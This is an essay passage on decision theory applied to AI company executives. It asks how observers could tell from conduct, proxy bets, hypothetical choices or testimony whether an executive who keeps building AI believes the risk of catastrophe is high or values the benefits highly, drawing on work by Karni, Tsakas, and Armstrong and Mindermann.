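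Repetition does help if executives sometimes act by mistake. Suppose an executive has a 10 percent chance, independently each time, of doing the opposite of what they prefer. After one decision to build, the second observer thinks it 95 percent likely that the executive acted by mistake. After five such decisions, both observers are more than 99 percent sure that the executive prefers to build. From then on, their estimates stay very close to 22 and 0.45 percent, however many times they see the same choice.

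Each observer can claim to be making ordinary assumptions about people. In Jones's model, a cautious person who expects AI to bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate has an *R* between 2 and 3, which is consistent with the first observer's view. If Häggström is right that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk, their *R* is at least 99, as the second observer's view requires. Most people have never had to think about such a choice, so assuming "ordinary values" does not determine a number here, although it does in the footbridge case.

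A different kind of observation could help in principle. *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni, 2007) considers people who choose both an action that affects their risks and a bet on the outcome, such as someone who takes up exercise and buys life insurance. The observer sees how they rank such pairs before and after receiving relevant news, such as a medical test result. If the actions and the news are varied enough, and several other conditions hold, only one set of probabilities fits the rankings. One condition is that, for each possible outcome, there is some action under which the person cares how much money they receive. This condition fails if money is worthless after human extinction, whatever the person does.

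### Dropping the assumption of rationality

Both observers assumed that, apart from slips, the executive maximizes expected utility. Real people procrastinate, follow habits and fool themselves, and an observer who allows for this learns even less from their choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them.

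Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function describes how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including the person's biases and false beliefs. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

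Their first theorem is that any reward function at all fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless. They also construct three bizarre explanations that fit whatever a person does. Applied to an AI executive, these are:

- The executive values nothing, and builds AI anyway.
- The executive values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
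- The executive hates everything they do, and always picks the worst available action.

If we assume the executive maximizes expected utility, the decision to build implies that *p* was no higher than 1/(1 + *R*). Without that assumption, the decision doesn't establish even this limit. An executive with a credence of 30 percent and an *R* of 4 has an expected utility of −0.5 for building, but might build anyway out of habit, or because they can't face telling thousands of employees to go home.

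Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't rule out the bizarre explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Each bizarre explanation consists of that shortest program plus a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

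Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't establish whether they want an outcome or its opposite either. If we reverse both what a person wants and how they pursue it in any sensible account of them, the two reversals cancel. The new account predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any extra code to describe. An observer guided by simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an executive who competently tries to protect humanity from one who wants to destroy it but reliably does the opposite of what would achieve this.

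Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the bizarre ones because it has to include a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language used to write the accounts, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, but computer scientists have not agreed on what that means. The claim about reversed desires is less open to doubt because it does not need the sensible account to be complicated.

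Researchers have made progress by assuming more about people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This is possible because the researchers decide in advance which biases to consider. Observation alone can't supply assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these, which they call normative assumptions, would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

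Armstrong and Mindermann answer the everyday-inference objection in the same way. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Those shared assumptions explain why onlookers agree about the woman at the footbridge, but they do not help the two observers of the AI executive, who disagree about which values are normal when human extinction is at stake. Agreement has limits even for everyday behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

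An observer can learn more from the executive's choices by replacing expected utility with another definite rule. Baccelli discusses people who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by whichever probability makes it look worst. Suppose an executive's range for catastrophe is 10 to 30 percent. They will judge a bet that pays after a catastrophe using 10 percent, and a bet that pays otherwise using 30 percent. To explain the same choices with a range half as high, 5 to 15 percent, the observer would have to double every utility in the catastrophe state. They would also have to multiply the utilities in the other state by 0.90/0.95, or 0.95, to fit the first bet, and by 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, to fit the second. No single rescaling fits both bets, so the observer can identify the range, provided that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't also depend on which option the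 person chose.

Baccelli warns that such a range may combine the person's beliefs with their dislike of uncertainty. An executive with a wide range might be unsure about the danger or just cautious. The method also needs bets whose prizes would still matter if a catastrophe happened, which rules out ordinary bets on extinction.

### Whether there is a true credence to find

Some decision theorists would say that the observers are looking for a true credence that doesn't exist. On their view, a person has preferences, and a credence is only a number in a formula that represents them. If two formulas predict the same choices, there is no fact about which one contains the person's true credence. They regard state-independent utility as a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, writes that true probability makes sense only as a primitive notion "revealed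 by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

If this view is right, the dispute about AI executives largely disappears. A critic might say that an executive has a credence of 1 percent and an *R* of 66, while a defender says 25 percent and an *R* of 2. Both would be describing the same preferences in different notation, so neither could be right while the other was wrong.

Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, also calls state independence a convention, but concludes that the resulting probability need not represent what the person believes. If Eliezer Yudkowsky would have no use for money after human extinction, the convention gives him a credence of zero in extinction, even though he has spent years warning about it. A theorist may define a number this way, but calling it Yudkowsky's belief would mislead other people.

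Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sides with Karni, but sceptics need not agree with him to accept his result. He shows that, under certain conditions, a wider set of choices that includes bets on a second event can determine a single credence. A sceptic who thinks beliefs only summarise choices can call this credence a parameter of a larger formula. Even on that view, whether two credences are equivalent depends on which choices the summary has to cover.

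### When the difference matters

The distinction does not matter for predicting a person's choices among the same acts. In *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, Grant and Karni (2002) accept this. Baccelli accepts it too, but calls it a "non-starter" as a reply to anyone who wants to find out what a person believes.

An observer may want to know what someone believes in order to use the belief as evidence. Tsakas gives the example of a man left paralysed by a neurological disease. His wife thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. An extra dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. She therefore bets as if the odds of recovery were 0.1 × 81 to 0.9 × 1, or 9 to 1, and an observer who assumes state independence infers that she puts his chance of recovery at 90 percent. The man's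 employer will renew his contract only if the chance is above 80 percent, so an employer who relied on her bets would renew it, although she thinks he will probably stay paralysed.

A government that consults AI executives is in the employer's position. Suppose it would license a new model only if the developer's executive put the chance of catastrophe below 5 percent. It would grant the licence to an executive who puts the chance at 1 percent and refuse it to one who puts it at 25 percent, even though both have acted identically.

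The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to use incentives to change a person's behaviour. Grant and Karni imagine a concert producer who hires an advertising agent. The agent thinks high, moderate and low demand are equally likely. A wide campaign would guarantee at least moderate demand, but the producer can't see which campaign the agent runs. The agent also secretly envies the producer, and so values the same pay 1.5 times as much when demand is moderate, and 2.5 times as much when it is low, as when it is high.

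The producer infers from the agent's bets, assuming state independence, that the agent gives the three levels of demand probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent. The producer therefore offers $16 if demand is high or moderate and nothing if it is low. The agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount, so $16 gives a utility of 4 before any adjustment for envy. A wide campaign takes the agent 3 units of effort and a narrow one takes 1.

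| | Wide campaign | Narrow campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What the producer thinks the agent will get | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| What the agent really expects to get | (4 + 6)/2 − 3 = 2 | (4 + 6 + 0)/3 − 1 = 2.33 |

The producer expects the agent to run the wide campaign, believing the agent has nothing to lose by it. (Slightly higher pay would break the tie in the producer's calculation without changing what the agent does.) The agent runs the narrow one, and the producer's expected profit is about $99 instead of $134. In a second version of the example, the agent's envy affects their mood but not the value of their pay. The producer then gets the agent's probabilities right, but the contract still fails because the producer gets the utilities wrong.

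The same thing could happen with AI. Take the two executives who both build, one with a credence of 25 percent and payoffs of +1 and −2, and the other with a credence of 1 percent and payoffs of +0.758 and −50. Suppose both agree that a safety measure would halve the risk, and the measure would reduce each one's payoffs by 0.3. Halving the risk is worth 0.375 to the first executive, so he or she would adopt the measure voluntarily. It is worth only 0.254 to the second, who would need a subsidy or a legal requirement. A government that knew only that both were building could not tell which policy it needed.

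A change of values can also distinguish the two executives. Suppose each company's board appoints a new chief executive who accepts the old one's estimate of the danger but has an *R* of 10, and so a cutoff of about 9 percent. The successor who accepts the 25 percent estimate stops, while the one who accepts the 1 percent estimate carries on.

Blame also depends on the distinction. Many legal systems treat people who knowingly take a serious risk more harshly than people who carelessly fail to notice one. If AI caused a disaster, investigators would want to know whether the executive had gone ahead believing the chance of disaster was 25 percent or sincerely believing it was 1 percent. In the first case they would condemn the executive's values, and in the second they would ask whether the executive had ignored the evidence. Someone who thinks the two descriptions differ only in notation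 would have to say that there was no fact for the investigators to find.

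## Evidence other than conduct: proxy bets, hypothetical choices and direct questions

An investigator who wants to know whether an executive went ahead with a credence of 25 percent or 1 percent needs more than a record of what the executive did. The investigator could ask, but the answer may be worthless as evidence if the executive has nothing to lose by lying. Decision theorists have therefore looked for questions that separate belief from value and, where possible, for ways to reward honest answers.

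### Choices under stipulated probabilities

One way to learn about a person's values is to tell them the probability instead of inferring it. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, describe a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. Before seeing any forecast, the fan might decide to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10 percent. By the formula 1/(1 + *R*), this means that, compared with watching at home, sitting in the rain is nine times as bad for the fan as a dry afternoon at the stadium is good. If the fan sets off without checking the forecast, their own credence in rain must be below 10 percent.

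An observer could ask an AI executive at what probability of extinction they would stop building. An answer of one third means that *R* is 2, and an answer of 1.5 percent means that *R* is about 66. To infer the executive's credence in extinction, the observer also needs a fact about their actual preferences. Suppose the executive would be indifferent between building and stopping if success had only a two-thirds chance of bringing its benefits, and otherwise left the world no better than stopping would. The odds of extinction multiplied by *R* must then be 2/3. If *R* is 2, the odds are 1/3 and the credence is 25 percent. If *R* is 66, the odds are 1/99 and the credence is 1 percent.

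Karni and Schmeidler prove a general version of this result. They assume that a person can rank both ordinary acts and hypothetical lotteries that specify the chance of each state as well as the prizes. A consistency axiom requires both rankings to put two options in the same order if the options differ only in what they yield in one state and the person considers that state possible. The person's probabilities are then unique, provided that in every state the person prefers some outcomes to others.

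An executive who wants to avoid extinction meets that condition, because in the catastrophe state, building leads to extinction and stopping avoids it. Hypothetical choices can therefore measure the executive's credence in extinction, which bets cannot do if money is worthless afterwards. Hypothetical choices can also show why someone ignores a state. A person who thinks extinction is impossible ignores it in real choices but still has preferences about it when told to assume a 10 percent risk.

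The theorem requires odd comparisons. The fan has to rank watching in the stadium in the rain against watching at home in sunshine, though nobody can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler admit that a real choice of this kind is hard to imagine, but they point out that someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land has exchanged one set of chances of dying for another.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) links a person's actual preferences to their preferences under a single hypothetical probability distribution. This takes less data, but *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that the choice of distribution is arbitrary and that the method does not guarantee a unique answer. An observer who asked the executive to assume a 30 percent risk instead of a 10 percent risk might derive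 a different credence. The earlier system of Karni and Schmeidler avoids this problem.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example with two currencies, suggested a related auxiliary experiment in which a person compares lotteries in different states. An observer might tell Mr Smith that a fair coin will decide whether his wife lives. He would be indifferent between $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies, so a dollar is worth half as much to him after her death. His real bets had suggested odds of 2 to 1 that she would live. Correcting for this difference in value makes the odds even, which is what he believes.

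No decent experimenter would toss that coin, so Mr Smith's answer has to be hypothetical. An executive's answer would be hypothetical too, and an executive who wanted to look responsible could claim a risk cutoff of 1 percent without having to act on it.

### Very large payments

Other theorists tried to use real money. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni 1999) offered methods that work best when the sums are enormous. Both methods depend on utility having limits, so that beyond some point further gains or losses hardly matter.

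An invented example shows why this helps. An executive has a 25 percent credence that AI will cause society to collapse, and will have $9 million if society survives and nothing if it collapses. The utility of *w* million dollars is *w*/(1 + |*w*|), which stays between −1 and 1. An observer offers a bet that wins a fixed sum if society collapses and loses the same sum otherwise. Among lotteries that win or lose that sum with known chances, the observer then finds the one the executive considers as good as the bet. If money were worth the same to the executive whether or not society collapsed, that lottery's chance of winning would equal the executive's credence in collapse.

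| Sum won or lost | Credence in collapse that the observer infers |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 94% |
| $10 million | 29% |
| $100 million | 25% |

The million-dollar bet misleads badly because a million matters far more to someone who has nothing. With $100 million at stake, winning takes the executive close to the upper limit in either state and losing takes them close to the lower one, so the distortion disappears. But a person who has $9 million cannot pay $100 million. Tsakas objects that this approach requires either extreme costs or hypothetical payments, and notes that its inventors knew this and saw no alternative at the time.

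Jaffray and Karni also proposed first working out, from a person's choices, what that person already stands to gain or lose in each state, and then allowing for this when interpreting the bets. This could account for an executive's shares, but not for an executive's concern about what happens to other people. And no payment is large enough to matter after human extinction.

### Why a stake spoils a forecast

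Forecasting researchers use smaller payments and usually assume that the forecaster has no outside interest in the result. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprint an analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler of what happens when that assumption fails. Kadane and Winkler compare three procedures:

- In a lottery procedure, the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance.
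- A scoring rule pays the expert for an accurate forecast.
- A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and the expert names a price for it.

If each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert however much they have, all three procedures reveal the expert's real probability. If extra dollars are worth less as the expert gets richer, the lottery procedure still works, provided the expert has no other stake in the event. The other two give the wrong probability even without a stake, though the error shrinks towards zero as the payments get smaller. If the expert also has a stake in this case, all three can fail.

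Suppose an executive with log utility will have $100 million if society survives and $10 million if it collapses. An extra dollar is then worth ten times as much to the executive after a collapse. If the executive's real credence in collapse is 25 percent and the payments are small, the best report under a quadratic scoring rule is 77 percent. The high report acts as insurance because it pays more if society collapses. In the earlier example, where a collapse made dollars nearly useless, the best report for the same credence was 3 percent. So an observer who knows only that an executive has a stake can't tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

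Many researchers now pay forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the effect of attitudes to financial risk. This method does not correct for a prize that is worth more to the forecaster in one state than in the other.

Tsakas found that one extra choice can at least reveal the direction of the error. In his example, a Democrat forecasts an election and then chooses between two coin tosses, each offering a prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign as possible outcomes. For an AI executive, the donation could be a grant for research that makes a collapse less likely. With the "together" toss, heads brings both the prize and the grant, and tails brings neither. With the "separate" toss, heads brings only the prize and tails only the grant.

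Both tosses give the same chance of the prize and the same chance of the grant, so the executive can prefer one only because the grant changes what the prize is worth. Suppose the grant would reduce the executive's credence in collapse from 25 to 20 percent, and the prize is worth 1 if society survives and 0.1 if it collapses. The prize has an expected value of 0.775 without the grant and 0.82 with it, so the executive chooses the toss that awards them together. An observer can conclude that the prize is worth more to this executive if society survives, and that the executive's forecast understated the risk. Choosing the separate toss would show that the forecast overstated it. The observer needs to know only that the executive expects the research to help, not how well it works, but can't tell from the choice how large the error is.

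### Tsakas's proxy method

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) later found a way to recover the credence itself by adding a second event, called a proxy, that is informative about the first. The person must have no stake in the proxy once the first event is settled.

He returns to the man with the neurological disease, whose wife values money far more if he recovers. A doctor has predicted that he will recover. The wife learns that this doctor is equally likely to be an expert, whose report is informative, or a charlatan, whose report is pure noise. The observer doesn't ask her how likely her husband is to recover. Instead, the observer asks her two questions about the doctor:

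- If your husband recovers, what is the probability that the report was noise? Call her answer *a*.
- If he stays paralysed, what is the probability that the report was noise? Call her answer *b*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6. (Tsakas uses equivalent numbers for a drug trial.) Let *m* be her overall probability of recovery after hearing about the report, when she doesn't know whether it was noise. Her two answers, weighted by *m* and 1 − *m*, must average out to the 50 percent chance of noise that she was told:

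0.2 × *m* + 0.6 × (1 − *m*) = 0.5

The solution is *m* = 0.25. The observer can now fill in her probability for every combination:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report was noise | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The report was informative | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the report was noise, her credence that her husband will recover is 0.05/0.50, or 10 percent. Noise carries no information about his condition, so this must also be her original credence. If she learned that the report was informative, her credence would rise to 0.20/0.50, or 40 percent.

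The observer can pay her for honest answers to both questions. She answers both in advance, and the payment depends on the answer that applies to what happens. A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers, whether the doctor was an expert or a charlatan. Her bets on noise and on an informative report therefore have weights of 0.05 × 81 and 0.20 × 81. The 81s cancel, and the ratio of 1 to 4 gives *a* = 0.2.

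Tsakas needs four conditions:

1. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which kind of doctor made the prediction.
2. Noise leaves her original credence unchanged.
3. She accepts the announced 50 percent chance of noise.
4. She thinks that the proxy and the recovery are related, so *a* and *b* differ.

If the event has more than two possible outcomes, the proxy must have at least as many, and the person's answers for the different outcomes must be linearly independent. An observer can use choices to test the fourth condition if the first holds. Choices can sometimes show that one of the other three is false, but they can never confirm any of them. Tsakas argues in defence that an observer can look for a proxy that makes the assumptions believable. Econometricians do much the same when they look for a suitable instrumental variable, which affects the outcome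 they study only through the cause they want to measure.

The third condition is easier to violate than it looks. A wife who considers recovery very unlikely may suspect that any doctor who predicts it is a charlatan, and put the chance that the prediction is noise well above 50 percent. Similarly, an executive who thinks AI is safe might distrust the source of an alarming report and dismiss it.

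A drug trial avoids this problem because a random draw decides whether the husband gets the drug or a placebo, and his chances of recovery do not affect the draw. A gene can also serve as a proxy if people know that half of all men carry it and that it is linked to recovery. The wife's actual credence is then the one she holds before learning whether her husband has the gene. With the same answers as before, this is 25 percent, not 10. Tsakas also discusses the head of a drug company who has a stake in how many patients a new drug cures, and suggests using the patients' ages as a proxy.

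In practice, people may find the two questions confusing, distrust the payment scheme or revise their beliefs in ways that break Bayes' rule. Tsakas suggests separately measuring the errors people make when they revise beliefs and correcting for them, and leaves the other practical details to future experiments. Small errors matter because if the wife answers 0.55 instead of 0.6 to the second question, her inferred credence falls from 10 to about 6 percent.

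### A proxy question for an AI executive

Tsakas's drug trial suggests how someone might apply his method to AI companies, though he does not do so himself. Suppose a foundation tosses a coin to decide whether to fund a large safety research programme, and keeps the result secret until 2040. The event is a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 100 million people before then but leaves courts, banks and a working currency. An interviewer asks the executive how likely it is that the foundation did not fund the programme, first if the disaster happens and then if it does not.

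In the table below, every executive thinks that the programme would cut the risk by two fifths:

| Credence in the disaster without the programme | Credence with it | "No programme", if the disaster happens | "No programme", if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 6% | 62.5% | 48.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 62.5% | 49.99% |

The executives all give the same answer to the first question, so the interviewer has to tell them apart by how far their second answer falls below 50 percent. This works reasonably well for distinguishing 25 percent from 1 percent, but distinguishing 1 percent from 0.1 percent is nearly impossible because few people can say whether they mean 49.9 or 49.99. The payment wouldn't encourage much effort either. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a maximum payment of $1 million, an executive whose true answer is 49.9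 percent loses only about $1 on average by rounding to 50.

The coin must also be informative. An executive who thought the research useless would answer 50 percent to both questions, whatever their credence in the disaster. Finally, once the outcome is known, the executive must not care whether the foundation funded the programme. This last condition might fail if the executive had publicly called such research a waste of money and expected people to blame them after a disaster.

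For human extinction, nobody could settle a bet on the first question, because no one would be left to open the foundation's records or collect the money. The second question still works, since it applies only if humanity survives. Three executives from the discussion of safety spending show what the interviewer would lose:

| Credence in extinction without the programme | Credence with it | "No programme", if humanity survives (paid) | "No programme", if it doesn't (unpaid) |
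|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 60% | 48.4% | 51% |
| 25% | 20% | 48.4% | 56% |
| 10% | 4% | 48.4% | 71% |

These executives would pay the same amount for the programme and now give the same paid answer, but that answer does set a lower limit on their credence. From 48.4 percent, the interviewer can work out that humanity's chance of survival without the programme is about 94 percent of its chance with it. The risk without the programme must therefore be at least about 6 percent, even if the programme would remove all of it. To find out how far the credence exceeds that limit, the interviewer has only the unpaid answer, which the executive has no financial reason to give honestly.

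### Interviews, private messages and testimony

If the method depends on an unrewarded answer anyway, an interviewer might simply ask the executive for a probability. How informative the reply is depends on who is listening and what the executive wants from them.

| Setting | Reasons to overstate the risk | Reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interview | To make the product sound powerful or to win support for regulation | To avoid alarming customers and investors |
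| Private message | To recruit someone who worries about AI or to win a larger safety budget | To reassure a business partner or to protect the company if lawyers later read the message |
| Testimony under oath | To encourage rules that would hold back rivals | To avoid restrictions or legal liability |

Private messages are not necessarily more honest than public ones. An executive trying to hire a worried researcher may exaggerate in private and be more careful on television. The most useful private evidence would be a figure that the executive needed to get right, such as one in an internal plan that sets the company's safety budget, especially if it was not written for an audience.

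An oath adds a penalty for lying, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did not believe the stated figure. Conduct cannot prove this, for the same reasons that credences are hard to infer from it, but a message from the same week giving a very different number might. So testimony is most useful when investigators already have the executive's private records and the executive knows it. Witnesses can also avoid the subject, as Altman did before Congress in 2023, or say truthfully that they have no precise number.

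A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. If an executive tells investors that the product might kill everyone, and gains nothing by it, the warning probably reflects a real worry. The same warning is weaker evidence if the executive gives it to a regulator while asking for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Some of these motives don't apply to the early statements that Lovely collected, but those statements may be out of date.

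### What a statement adds to conduct

Even a biased statement can be useful if the observer knows the direction of the bias. Suppose an executive has good reason to play down the danger and still says the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The executive's true credence is then at least 10 percent. Since the executive builds, *R* must be below 9, so the observer also learns something about the executive's values.

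This doesn't work if the executive has a reason to exaggerate. If such an executive says 10 percent, the true credence is at most 10 percent and could be 0.1 percent. Someone with a credence of 0.1 percent would build with any *R* below 999, so the 10 percent statement and the decision to build are consistent with an executive who regards extinction as hundreds of times as bad as success is good. To use a public warning, an observer therefore first has to decide whether commercial pressure pushes executives to overstate the risk or to understate it, which critics and defenders already disagree about.

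If an observer accepts a stated credence as sincere, the decision to build constrains the executive's values instead of his beliefs. At Musk's higher figure of 20 percent, for example, his *R* would have to be below 4. This favours the second reading, belief with other goals, but doesn't show what those goals are. It also holds only if the stated figure is the credence that guides his work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this is true of everything executives sincerely say.

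An interviewer can check this by asking an executive how high they think the risk is and how high it would have to be for them to stop. If the executive puts the risk at 20 percent, says they would stop if it were above 5 percent, and says they intend to keep building, at least one of these statements cannot describe what guides their decisions. The interviewer can then ask which one they would take back.
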